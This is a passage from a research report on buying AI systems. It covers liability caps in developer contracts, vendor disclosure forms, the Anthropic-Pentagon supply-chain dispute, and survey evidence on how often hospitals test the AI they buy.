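The standard business terms of Anthropic and OpenAI divide the risks similarly. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 23, 2026 with OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025. OpenAI has since replaced that agreement, but the version dated January 1, 2026 keeps the exclusion of indirect damages and the cap on liability, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

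| | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None; the service comes "as is" | The service will match its documentation in all material respects; otherwise "as is" |
| Who checks outputs | The customer decides whether they suit its use and whether a person should review them | The customer alone evaluates accuracy and suitability |
| Cap on damages | The customer's fees for the previous 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence and willful misconduct |
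| Outside claims the developer pays for | Intellectual property claims, with no cap | Intellectual property claims, with no cap |
| Outside claims the customer pays for | Claims about its data or about uses that break the rules, with no cap | The same, plus claims about any application it builds, with no cap |
| How the developer can stop service | 30 days' notice for any reason; can suspend sooner, for example over suspected misuse or a large rise in costs | Can end the contract over an uncorrected breach; can suspend for legal reasons, violations or security emergencies |

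The developers' indemnities would cover a photographer's lawsuit over a copied image, but not a claim by a patient who received the wrong dose or an applicant whom a hiring tool unfairly rejected. This makes some sense, because copyright risk comes largely from training data that customers can't inspect, so the developer can avoid it most easily. But wrong answers also come partly from training, and the developers leave customers with nearly all of that risk.

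Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers also lose the indemnity if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features. This gives them a reason to keep the filters on, and it works because OpenAI can often tell whether they did. The indemnity also lapses if the customer modifies an output or combines it with another company's products. Read literally, that exclusion covers most of what integrators sell. The same terms make users responsible for an agent's actions and for supervising it in proportion to the possible consequences.

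These terms are still better than many customers get. TermScout, which rates contracts, and Stanford University's CodeX center reported in March 2025 that 88 percent of AI vendors capped their own liability. Only 33 percent offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, and 17 percent of contracts promised that the product would match its documentation.

A liability cap based on fees sets the same limit on what the developer could owe each customer that pays the same amount. A company that spends $50,000 a year on drafting restaurant menus can recover as much as one that spends $50,000 on checking medication doses. Developers can reasonably argue that without a cap they would have to charge everyone for the risks of the most dangerous uses. But the cap gives them little contractual reason to improve their models for high-stakes work unless the customers doing that work pay more.

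### How terms pass through an integrator

The model company's terms affect the insurer even though the two have no contract. Anthropic lets a customer build its model into products for others, but requires the customer to warn users to check the model's factual statements before relying on them. OpenAI's 2025 agreement holds the customer responsible for everything people do through the customer's application. An integrator that accepts such terms will want its own customers to accept similar ones, so that it isn't left with duties it can't perform.

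The insurer therefore takes over the duty to evaluate outputs from the software firm, but doesn't receive the information it needs to do so. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, if an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI notifies the account holder, in this case the software firm, which then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. An update that makes the system read a water-damage exclusion slightly more broadly probably wouldn't count as reduced functionality, so OpenAI might not notify even the software firm.

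Liability is also lopsided. If a household sued OpenAI over a refusal by an assistant that the software firm had built on OpenAI's model, the 2025 agreement would make the firm cover OpenAI's costs without a cap, because the claim concerned the firm's application. If the firm sued OpenAI over the same fault, OpenAI's liability would usually be capped. Anthropic's terms are milder on this point, requiring the customer to cover claims about its data and prohibited uses but not every claim about its application.

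Buyers with more bargaining power can get more stable terms. Anthropic can change its standard commercial terms 30 days after posting the new text. But under its terms for US government buyers who order through the reseller Carahsoft, the service-specific rules attached to an order are the version in force when the order begins.

Audit rights stop at the software firm for much the same reason as notices do. A contract normally gives a buyer rights only against the company that signed it, and the software firm can't grant access it doesn't have. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the software firm can ask once a year for a copy of an independent security audit. The report is confidential, and the people the firm may share it with include employees, contractors and agents but not customers, so the insurer would need OpenAI's permission to read it.

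The report would not help much with wrongful refusals anyway. Anthropic also offers customers audit reports, including SOC 2 reports, for which an independent accountant examines a company's security and related controls. Such an audit can establish who can open customer files, but it does not test whether a model reads an insurance policy correctly. The main text of Anthropic's terms gives customers no right to audit the model, although a separate addendum governs personal data. Anthropic has a right to ask customers for information about how they use its service.

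Developers have good reasons to refuse individual audits. Thousands of customers would ask for the same inspection, and each inspection would risk exposing trade secrets and other customers' data. One outside audit of a model's behavior, which every integrator could share with its buyers, would avoid most of these problems. Until such audits exist, the insurer should probably use its bargaining power to get what the software firm can provide, such as the assistant's instructions, its logs and notice of every model change.

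### What vendors told local governments

A buyer without audit rights can still question the vendor before signing. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, mostly cities, counties and state agencies, wrote a form for this called the AI FactSheet. It has 23 open-ended questions for vendors about a system's purpose, design, training data, performance and governance. More than 300 public bodies use it.

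*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed forms and interviews with 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored the answers on the forms from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (a substantive answer), using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for. Sixteen of the 39 forms got the top score for describing intended uses and limits. On training data, 22 got the lowest score and ten got the middle one. One vendor had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" but did not say what the images showed. Even vendors with middling scores rarely explained how they got the data or which populations it represented. For example, one vendor had trained a permitting tool on past project files from several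 municipalities but did not name the municipalities.

The forms were no better at reporting performance. Twenty-one reported no results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. (A summary elsewhere in the study puts 22 forms in the lowest category.) Some vendors that gave numbers did not say what they had tested on. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing." Others gave business results instead, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it takes to write a report. No vendor reported a test on a public dataset, so an agency could not use the forms to compare two products.

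The interviews suggest several reasons for the gaps. Vendors expect anything they write to a public agency to become public under freedom-of-information laws, and they don't want competitors to see their methods. The coalition also publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them as advertising. Its reviewers mainly check the answers for completeness rather than accuracy. Many vendors build on another company's model, so they can't describe its training data. Some wrote that performance depended on the customer's data and instructions, which is often true but leaves the agency to find out for itself how well the system performs.

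Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are worth keeping as a way to start a conversation. If a vendor writes that it controls bias through mandatory human review, the agency can ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. One official said a vendor had answered imperfectly but openly because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it. A vendor said sharing more had brought it more opportunities with state and local governments. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone, and recommend combining them with pilots, independent audits and exchanges of experience between agencies.

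The study's counts of missing information are better supported than its case for dialogue, because anyone with the forms and the rubric can repeat the scoring, while the benefits of dialogue are based on what participants said in interviews. The study did not check whether later conversations produced the missing test results, or whether agencies that used the form bought safer systems. The researchers also partnered with the coalition's leaders, and none of the vendors they interviewed had more than 200 staff. Larger vendors may have more evidence to share, or may get more legal advice against sharing it.

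Unlike a city, a private buyer such as the insurer is generally not subject to freedom-of-information laws, so it can sign a confidentiality agreement and ask for the details that vendors keep off public forms.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and limits on use

Developers also use contracts to limit what customers do with their models. These limits can protect people who have no contract with anyone in the chain. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested how far a developer can maintain such limits when the customer is very powerful.

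The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Anthropic's model Claude to an internal platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) describes them.

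Anthropic refused a final demand on February 26, 2026. On March 3, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in his department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The Pentagon holds that the military, not a private supplier, should decide which lawful uses of its tools are safe. It also feared that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation. As evidence, it cited the company's ability to change the model's weights and safeguards, and an Anthropic executive's questions about how a contractor had used Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic answered that the episode reflected a misunderstanding and that it has no back door or remote "kill switch."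 Anthropic had also stated its limits openly in the contract.

The California court's March order (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*) pointed out that nobody disputes the Pentagon's right to stop buying Claude and find a vendor with looser terms. The lawsuits concern whether the Pentagon could also label Anthropic a security risk. It did so under two different laws, and the courts have reached different results.

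On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation made under the narrower law. She found it undisputed that Anthropic has no back-door access to its model once the military deploys it in a national security system. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden from users.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority held that the broader 2018 law requires no bad motive, because its definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic influences Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the court did not expect the military to keep using an old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its contract.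 She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). In mid-November, the case was still open and the designation remained in place (Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026)). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)), though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

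Whatever happens to the label, the majority's point about new versions applies to any organization that depends on someone else's model. A buyer can get a promise that the developer cannot switch the model off, but the developer still controls what the next version will and won't do. The Pentagon could not negotiate an end to that control, even with far more buying power than a regional insurer.

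But usage limits only work if the developer learns about a prohibited use, which is hard when the model runs inside a contractor's product or on a closed network. In this case, Anthropic had raised its concerns with the contractor Palantir after the operation, according to press reports that Anthropic gave the court. Usage limits also restrict what a model may be used for, not how well it must perform, so a ban on autonomous weapons doesn't protect a household whose claim an assistant misreads.

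### A $2 million error under capped contracts

Suppose, with invented figures, that the insurer discovers the water-damage error after a year. It has to pay 400 households, but it already owed them that money. The extra costs total $2 million: $600,000 to reread all 4,000 refusals from that year, $400,000 in interest and compensation, and $1 million in legal fees and fines.

The insurer pays the software firm $300,000 a year, and their contract caps damages at 12 months' fees. The software firm sells the same assistant to nine other insurers, which suffer the same loss from the same update. It pays the model company $500,000 a year to cover all ten insurers, and that contract has a similar cap. In the table, every claim for damages succeeds.

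| | Loss or damages owed | Most it can recover | What it bears | Share of the $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten insurers | $20 million | $3 million | $17 million | 85% |
| Software firm | $3 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million | 12.5% |
| Model company | $0.5 million | 0 | $0.5 million | 2.5% |

The insurers would probably recover less than this. An insurer can collect only if it shows that the software firm broke a promise, and the contract may contain no promise about correct recommendations. The software firm would have the same trouble with a model company that sells its service "as is." A promise to match the documentation would help only if the documentation covered household insurance exclusions, which is unlikely. A court might also treat the fines and compensation as indirect losses, but that wouldn't change the result here because the cost of rereading the files is already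 twice the cap.

The model company's share gives it little reason to prevent such errors. If $600,000 of extra testing would have caught this error, it would have saved the insurers and the software firm many times that amount, but the model company would have spent more than the most it could have to pay for the error. The company might still do the testing to keep its customers, if they could trace the fault to its model.

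The insurer could negotiate a higher cap. At five times the annual fee, its own share would fall from $1.7 million to $500,000. But if all ten insurers got the same terms, the software firm would owe $15 million for a single bad update. It might go bankrupt before paying, and the insurers could then recover only what its assets and insurance covered. A right to test each new version before the assistant switches to it could be worth more to the insurer and would cost the software firm less.

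### What insurance covers and whose behavior it changes

Liability insurance can cover some of the losses that a capped contract leaves with the buyer. Many business policies were written before generative AI and don't mention it, so whether they cover an AI error depends on their general wording. Insurers have started to exclude generative AI explicitly. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from the insurance data company Verisk that remove it from general liability policies, which mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability, which is more relevant to the regional insurer's problem.

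Other companies sell policies specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, often by backing a vendor's guarantee to its customers. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than initially expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links insurance for AI agents to a safety standard and testing.

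A performance policy could easily fail to cover the claims assistant's error, which affected only 1 percent of claims. If the policy paid only when overall accuracy fell by five percentage points, the insurer using the assistant would collect nothing for 400 wrongful refusals. To be covered, it would have to recognize before signing that it needed a separate measure for refusals or for water-damage claims.

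Insurance can also weaken a buyer's incentive to test. Suppose a company could test every update to its AI software for $60,000 a year, reducing the yearly chance of a $2 million error from 10 to 4 percent. Without insurance, the company would bear $1.7 million of that loss after recovering $300,000 from the software firm. Testing would reduce its average losses by $102,000 a year, which is more than the tests cost. If a policy paid everything above the first $250,000, testing would reduce the company's average losses by only $15,000 a year, so it would stop testing.

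If the buyer skipped testing, the insurer would lose the $87,000 a year that testing would have saved it. It could offer a discount of at least $45,000 to clients that test, or refuse to cover those that don't. Either would restore the buyer's incentive to test, as long as the insurer can tell a serious test from a token one. It may be better at this than any single buyer, because it can compare losses across many clients and learn which tests prevented them.

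That advantage is weaker for AI than for fires or car accidents. A fire at one office rarely spreads to the other clients, but one model update can affect all ten insurers. An underwriter that covered all of them would face ten claims at once, which is a good reason to limit cover for AI or exclude it.

Insurance also does little to shift costs back to the software firm or the model company. An underwriter that has paid a claim can usually take over its client's right to sue the software firm, but it gets no better rights than the client had. The $300,000 cap still applies, and there is no contract with the model company. A policy like this may lead the insurer to test more carefully, but costs stay the same for the model company, which could retrain the model.

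## Surveys of how much AI is bought and how often buyers test it

Many companies, and probably a growing number, are in the same position as the regional insurer. Surveys of corporate AI use tend to cover purchases but not testing, so they can't show how many buyers test what they bought. American hospitals are an exception, because the American Hospital Association asks them both where their AI comes from and whether they have tested it on their own patients.

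### How much AI companies buy

In November 2025, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 executives and technical leaders at American companies that already used AI. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) reports that these companies bought the AI for 76 percent of their use cases and built the rest. A year earlier, Menlo put the purchased share at 53 percent. Menlo invests in companies that sell AI, including Anthropic and several makers of business software, so it benefits if customers come to see buying as normal.

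The two percentages also measure different things. The 2024 figure is a share of AI "solutions" and the 2025 figure is a share of "use cases", and one product can serve several uses. If the average purchased product in 2024 served 2.8 times as many uses as the average home-built one, the 53 percent of solutions that were purchased would already have accounted for 76 percent of use cases. Companies probably did shift toward buying, but these surveys don't show by how much.

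Menlo's figures on how AI is bought matter more for safety. About 27 percent of spending on AI applications goes to products that individual employees adopt before their employer does, compared with 7 percent for traditional software. Counting employees who pay with their own credit cards could bring the share close to 40 percent. These employees probably started using the tools before anyone had run a local evaluation. When companies formally consider a product, 47 percent of AI deals reach production, compared with 25 percent for traditional software. Tully and colleagues think AI's value is obvious enough to cut short the usual purchasing process, which is when a buyer would normally ask for test results.

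Official statistics use better samples but are less informative about what share of AI is bought. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has asked firms that use AI how they acquired it, with options including ready-made commercial software, software modified by staff or contractors, and software written in-house. Ready-made software was the most common answer in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Firms could choose several answers, so the results don't give a purchased share to compare with Menlo's.

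Coding agents (AI systems that write and test software) have made building software cheaper. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents whose organizations regularly used AI, 32 percent said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents. The share was 41 percent in technology and 39 percent in health care, but 19 percent in insurance, where 40 people answered the question.

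This finding is compatible with a rise in buying, because an organization that canceled a single purchase would answer "yes" even if it bought fifty other products that year. The question also covers all kinds of software, much of which may contain no AI.

A company that builds this way usually still relies on a purchased model. If the insurer had a coding agent write its own claims assistant, it would pay one supplier for the agent, and the finished assistant would probably send every file to a developer's model through an API. The insurer would also have to do the testing before release that the software firm would otherwise have done, and a company that builds to save a license fee may not have budgeted for that. Menlo's survey suggests that most corporate building relies on purchased models, since writing instructions was the most common way to adapt a model and fine-tuning was still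 rare.

### How few developers stand behind the products

Companies that buy different products, or build their own, can still depend on the same few developers. Tully and colleagues estimate that Anthropic received 40 percent of business spending on language model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Open models, which a buyer can copy and keep unchanged, fell from 19 to 11 percent of the business market in a year.

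Cen and colleagues mapped the AI supply chain to measure dependence without a survey. Their software ran Google searches for news of partnerships, investments and similar deals involving each of 36 large model providers, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then read each page twice and listed the relationships described there. The researchers tried to check 50 of these by hand. They confirmed 45 in full, found one with the wrong status, and could not check four because the sources were unavailable.

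To measure concentration they used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists normally apply to market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Each s is one company's share of all relationships in the network. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same index value. The table covers established relationships between companies.

| Part of the network | Companies | Share held by the best-connected tenth | Equivalent number of equal companies |
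|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3,677 | 80% | 51 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 86% | 18 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 28 |

The index counts each relationship once, whether it is a small trial or a contract worth billions. Applying the same formula to Menlo's spending shares gives about 0.28, equivalent to fewer than four equal suppliers, compared with 28 when relationships are counted. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration. Spending is the more relevant measure for a buyer worried about what happens when a developer changes its model, but Menlo, which estimated the shares, is an investor in the market leader.

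The search started from 36 companies, which also affects the result because those companies were bound to appear in a large share of the relationships. The map is therefore better evidence that many organizations depend on these developers than of how concentrated that dependence is. The evidence on whether concentration is rising is mixed. Cen and colleagues conclude that it is, because the share held by the best-connected tenth has drifted upward. But the number of equal companies that would give the same level of concentration has also drifted upward, which normally indicates less concentration.

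The map is more useful for tracing indirect dependence, which market shares don't capture. In one entry, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. In another, ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's models through a license from Microsoft. A client of IBM could therefore depend on OpenAI without having chosen it. Switching vendors may not protect a buyer from a faulty update to a model that both vendors use. The map's entries need checking before anyone relies on them, because about 80 percent of the relationships, counted month by month, appear in only one document.

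### Where hospitals get their AI

The hospital survey goes to the chief executive of every American hospital, who is asked to pass it to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzed answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025, weighted to represent the whole country. It found that 77 percent of hospitals used generative AI, most often to draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the visit, and 69 percent used predictive AI, which estimates things such as a patient's risk of a serious infection.

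Hospitals could name more than one source for each type.

| Who developed the AI | Hospitals using generative AI | Hospitals using predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| A third-party developer | 85% | 68% |
| The vendor of the hospital's electronic records system | 61% | 74% |
| The hospital itself | 29% | 55% |

Richwine and colleagues think "self-developed" most often means that the hospital adapted a commercial product, for example by writing its own instructions for a model. A hospital that does this is an integrator as well as a deployer, and it still depends on the model's developer for alignment training.

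Hospitals that develop their own AI tools tend to be richer and to belong to larger organizations. Members of multi-hospital systems were 43 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to report developing their own predictive AI, after adjustment for size, ownership, finances and other characteristics. The difference for generative AI was 23 points. Hospitals with profit margins in the top fifth were also more likely to develop both kinds.

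Records vendors have a different advantage because their AI appears inside software that staff already use all day. Hospitals with AI from their records vendor reported about 2.5 more uses, out of 16 on the list, than other hospitals that use AI. Among hospitals that use AI to draft messages to patients, 77 percent rely only on the records vendor. Among hospitals that use chatbots for patients, which need less access to the records, 83 percent rely only on other sources. When AI comes as part of the records system, there may be no separate purchase to prompt a test.

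The share of US hospitals using generative AI within their records system nearly doubled in a year, from 32 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in 2025. Richwine and colleagues compare the 77 percent for 2025 with the 32 percent for 2024, which overstates the growth because the 2024 figure, from *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), counted only generative AI that was part of the records system.

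*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of hospitals unsure who developed their models rose from 1.0 percent in 2023 to 16.8 percent in 2024. The survey questions about AI use also changed between those years, which may explain part of the increase. A hospital that doesn't know who developed a model can't ask the developer for test results or report a fault to it.

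### How many hospitals test their models

The testing figures are older and cover only predictive AI. They come from the first national analysis, which Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025 using the 2023 survey. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 61 percent of the hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44 percent for bias. A model is biased in this sense if it works less well for some groups of patients than for others. Testing was more common at hospitals that had developed some of their own models.

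*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), from the US government's health technology office (ONC), reports much higher figures. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 82 percent had tested it for accuracy and 74 percent for bias. Most of the difference comes from which hospitals are counted as testing their models. The association asked hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated on their own data, with answers from "all" to "none". The 82 and 74 percent include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models.

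| Survey year | Which hospitals count | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nong and colleagues | 61% | 44% |
| 2023 | ONC: tested all or most models | 63% | 44% |
| 2023 | ONC: tested at least a few | 80% | 73% |
| 2024 | ONC: tested all or most models | 71% | 57% |
| 2024 | ONC: tested at least a few | 82% | 74% |

Nong and colleagues probably used a cut-off similar to that of the stricter count, because their results almost match it for 2023. On that count, testing rose clearly in a year because more of the hospitals that already did some testing had extended it to most of their models. The share of hospitals that tested any models hardly changed.

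Counting only hospitals that tested most or all of their models is closer to what patients need, because testing one model doesn't show how the others perform. Even that count depends on which hospitals the researchers include. Everson and colleagues used the same 2024 survey but a wider group of hospitals, and found that 66 percent had tested most or all of their models for accuracy and 53 percent for bias. About 47 percent of hospitals with predictive models tested most or all of them for both accuracy and bias and also monitored them after they were in use. About 33 percent did none of these three checks for most of their models.

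Few hospitals report doing no testing. In 2024, 15 percent answered "don't know" when asked about testing for accuracy, and 21 percent did when asked about bias. If ONC included those answers in its totals, as seems likely from the figures, only about 3 percent said they had tested no models for accuracy and about 5 percent said so for bias. So the person who knew most about the hospital's technology was more likely to answer "don't know" than to report no testing. Another department may have tested the models, or the hospital may have assumed that the vendor had.

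All these figures probably make hospitals look somewhat better than they are. Nobody checked the answers, and the survey does not define how thorough an evaluation has to be. A hospital that ran one model on a few dozen old records before launch could give the same answer as one that compares predictions with outcomes every month. Between 51 and 58 percent of hospitals responded in 2023 and 2024, and Huang and colleagues found that nonresponding hospitals were more often small, rural and independent. Weighting corrects for those differences, but hospitals with something good to report may also be more willing to reply, and weighting does not correct for that.

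Hospitals also test some uses less than others. Those that used models to predict risks for inpatients were more likely to report local evaluation than those that used them for billing or follow-up care. The researchers suspect that hospitals mistakenly believe administrative tools carry less risk, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Nong worries more about these tools than about clinical ones, because lawyers, quality staff and regulators already oversee clinical care. She told Tradeoffs, in *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025), that a model that sends patients to a collection agency faster can ruin them financially, even though it will not miss an infection.

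The records system at the University of California, San Francisco, included a tool to predict which patients would miss appointments, based on characteristics such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. The clinic would then book a second patient into the same slot, and if both came, each would get less time with the doctor. Clinicians noticed the problem and chose instead to offer likely no-shows flexible times, video visits and help with transportation, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. The tool could have passed an accuracy test, since it may have predicted absences well. The harm would have come from double-booking, which only the hospital could change.

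Clinical tools need local tests as well. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites an outside evaluation that found a widely sold model for predicting sepsis far less accurate than advertised.

These figures do not measure whether hospitals test generative AI, although more hospitals now use it than use predictive AI. Generative AI is also harder to test, because a hospital can compare a predicted infection with what happened to the patient but has no such record of what a summary should have contained. Skill at testing predictive models may help somewhat, but Everson and colleagues describe the methods for checking generative tools as still emerging.

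### Whether buying is the reason for less testing

Make-or-buy theory predicts that buyers will spend too little on local evaluation. The hospital results appear consistent with this, since hospitals that develop their own models test more. But those hospitals are also richer and have more technical staff, and either difference could explain the extra testing.

Suppose there are 100 rich hospitals and 100 poor ones. Rich hospitals test their models 80 percent of the time and poor ones 40 percent, whether or not they build any themselves. Seventy of the rich hospitals and 20 of the poor ones build some of their own models.

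| | Rich hospitals | Poor hospitals | Tested, all hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build some models | 56 of 70 tested | 8 of 20 tested | 64 of 90 (71%) |
| Only buy | 24 of 30 tested | 32 of 80 tested | 56 of 110 (51%) |

Builders test 20 percentage points more often in this example, even though building has no effect on testing. Researchers can adjust for money and system membership, which the survey and public accounts record. They can't easily adjust for skill, because nobody asked the hospitals how many of their employees could test a model. According to Fierce Healthcare, Nong and colleagues think skill is the likely explanation, since developing and evaluating a model take similar expertise.

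The survey's testing question also covers all of a hospital's models together, so no adjustment can separate the testing of purchased models from the testing of self-developed ones. Most hospitals that build models also buy them. In 2023, 79 percent of hospitals with predictive AI had models from their records vendor and 54 percent had self-developed ones, so at least 33 percent had both. A hospital with six models of its own and four purchased ones could test all of its own, ignore the purchased ones and truthfully answer that it tests "most". The higher testing rate among hospitals that build models therefore doesn't show whether they neglect the ones they buy, as the theory predicts.

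Between 2023 and 2024, the share of for-profit hospitals with self-developed predictive models fell from 83 to 43 percent, according to ONC. If building were the main reason for testing, testing should have fallen as well, but the shares testing for accuracy and for bias each went only from 85 to 83 percent. This is modest evidence against buying having a strong effect on testing. The 2024 sample had 222 for-profit hospitals, and if a few large chains own many of them, one decision at headquarters could change dozens of answers. A chain might also keep testing out of habit for a while after it stops building.

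Data on hospitals that use Epic, the leading records vendor, give a second reason to doubt that buying alone explains the gap. In 2024, 90 percent of Epic hospitals with predictive AI got some of it from their records vendor, compared with 59 percent of hospitals with other records systems. Yet 80 percent of the Epic hospitals tested their AI for accuracy, compared with 52 percent of the others. So hospitals can rely heavily on a vendor's models and still test them. Epic's customers may be better staffed, or its software may make testing easier.

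Hospitals that belong to a larger system also test their predictive AI much more often than independent hospitals do. The table gives the percentage of hospitals with predictive AI that tested it, apparently using the stricter count.

| | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent hospitals | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |

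Almost all the improvement in testing took place at hospitals in multi-hospital systems. Fixed costs may explain this, since a system can spread the cost of one testing team across its hospitals, while an independent hospital has to pay for the whole team or go without. Testing still has to use each hospital's own patients, but hospitals in a system can share staff, software and methods.

These comparisons suggest that a lack of money and skill explains missing tests more than buying itself does. Better access to vendors' information would lead many more buyers to test if contracts and secrecy were the main obstacles, but buyers who lack staff would leave most of the extra documents unread. A federal rule adopted under President Biden required vendors of certified health software to give customers information for evaluating AI tools, which Nong told Tradeoffs was an important first step.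 She also wants the government to help poorer hospitals with the testing, as it once helped them adopt electronic records through regional centers. She said those hospitals can currently either use tools they can't validate or go without AI that might help their patients.

Buying may still weaken safety in a way that testing rates don't capture, by making it easy for hospitals to adopt AI before they're ready to check its results. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that already used generative AI in 2024 with those that planned to start within a year. Hospitals with predictive AI from their records vendor were 22 percentage points more likely to have already started. Hospitals that did all three kinds of checking for most of their models were 12 points less likely to have started than those that did only one kind. It seems that a convenient supplier led some hospitals to start sooner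 and that more careful hospitals waited. But hospitals that did none of the checks also tended to start later than those that did one. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't show what caused these differences.

The comparison with independent hospitals is discouraging for the regional insurer, which has one claims department and no sister companies to share a testing team with. Insurers that use the same assistant could pay for one team together, and each could supply its own old claims for the tests. They would need to agree on how to protect customers' data and avoid sharing anything that competition law forbids, but each would pay much less than it would for its own team.

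### Who answers for an untested model

ONC found that in 2024, 74 percent of hospitals made more than one group accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter made four groups accountable. Sixty-six percent of hospitals gave the job to a special committee or task force, 60 percent to department heads, 55 percent to a senior executive and 41 percent to technology staff. Three percent made no one accountable.

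ONC compares this arrangement with the one at banks, where a model's users, risk managers and auditors each check it in turn. This works if each group has its own task, but if four groups share the same task, each may leave it to the others. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, one person should be responsible for each task for this reason. The many "don't know" answers about testing suggest that shared accountability sometimes leaves no one fully informed.

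Practice varied just as much in Nong's earlier interviews at 13 academic medical centers, which are among the best-equipped hospitals in the country. She told Tradeoffs that some had a standing committee that reviewed every AI tool, while at others a single person decided. Interviewees at only four of the 13 described considering fairness between groups of patients.

The question about accountability listed only people inside the hospital as possible answers, so its results can't show how many hospitals expect the vendor to do the testing. A vendor may expect the buyer to do it, as some did in their answers on the GovAI Coalition's forms.

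Blame for a harmful error is different from accountability for testing. Surveys about blame tend to measure views on who should be liable, rather than managers' expectations of who will be blamed. In *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care*, Khullar, Casalino and colleagues (2021) asked doctors and members of the American public who should be liable when care involving AI goes wrong. Respondents could name more than one party.

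| Who should be liable | Public | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 66% | 57% |
| The vendor | 33% | 44% |
| The health care organization | 23% | 29% |

Doctors were more likely than the public to hold vendors liable, but a majority of them still named the doctor. Both groups named the organization least often, although the organization usually chooses the tool, signs the contract and decides whether to pay for local tests. These answers predate generative AI, and they are opinions about who should be liable, not predictions of how courts would rule. If hospital managers share these opinions, they have less reason to pay for testing, because they can expect the doctor who followed a bad recommendation to get most of the blame.

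## Tests of what buyers can find and fix in a purchased system

A lack of money and skill seems to explain most of the missing tests at hospitals, but more of either wouldn't help if a useful test required access that only the vendor has. Several research teams have tried to test or repair an AI system as a buyer would, without access to the model's internals. They found many of the faults they looked for but fixed far fewer.

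### A sepsis model at hundreds of hospitals

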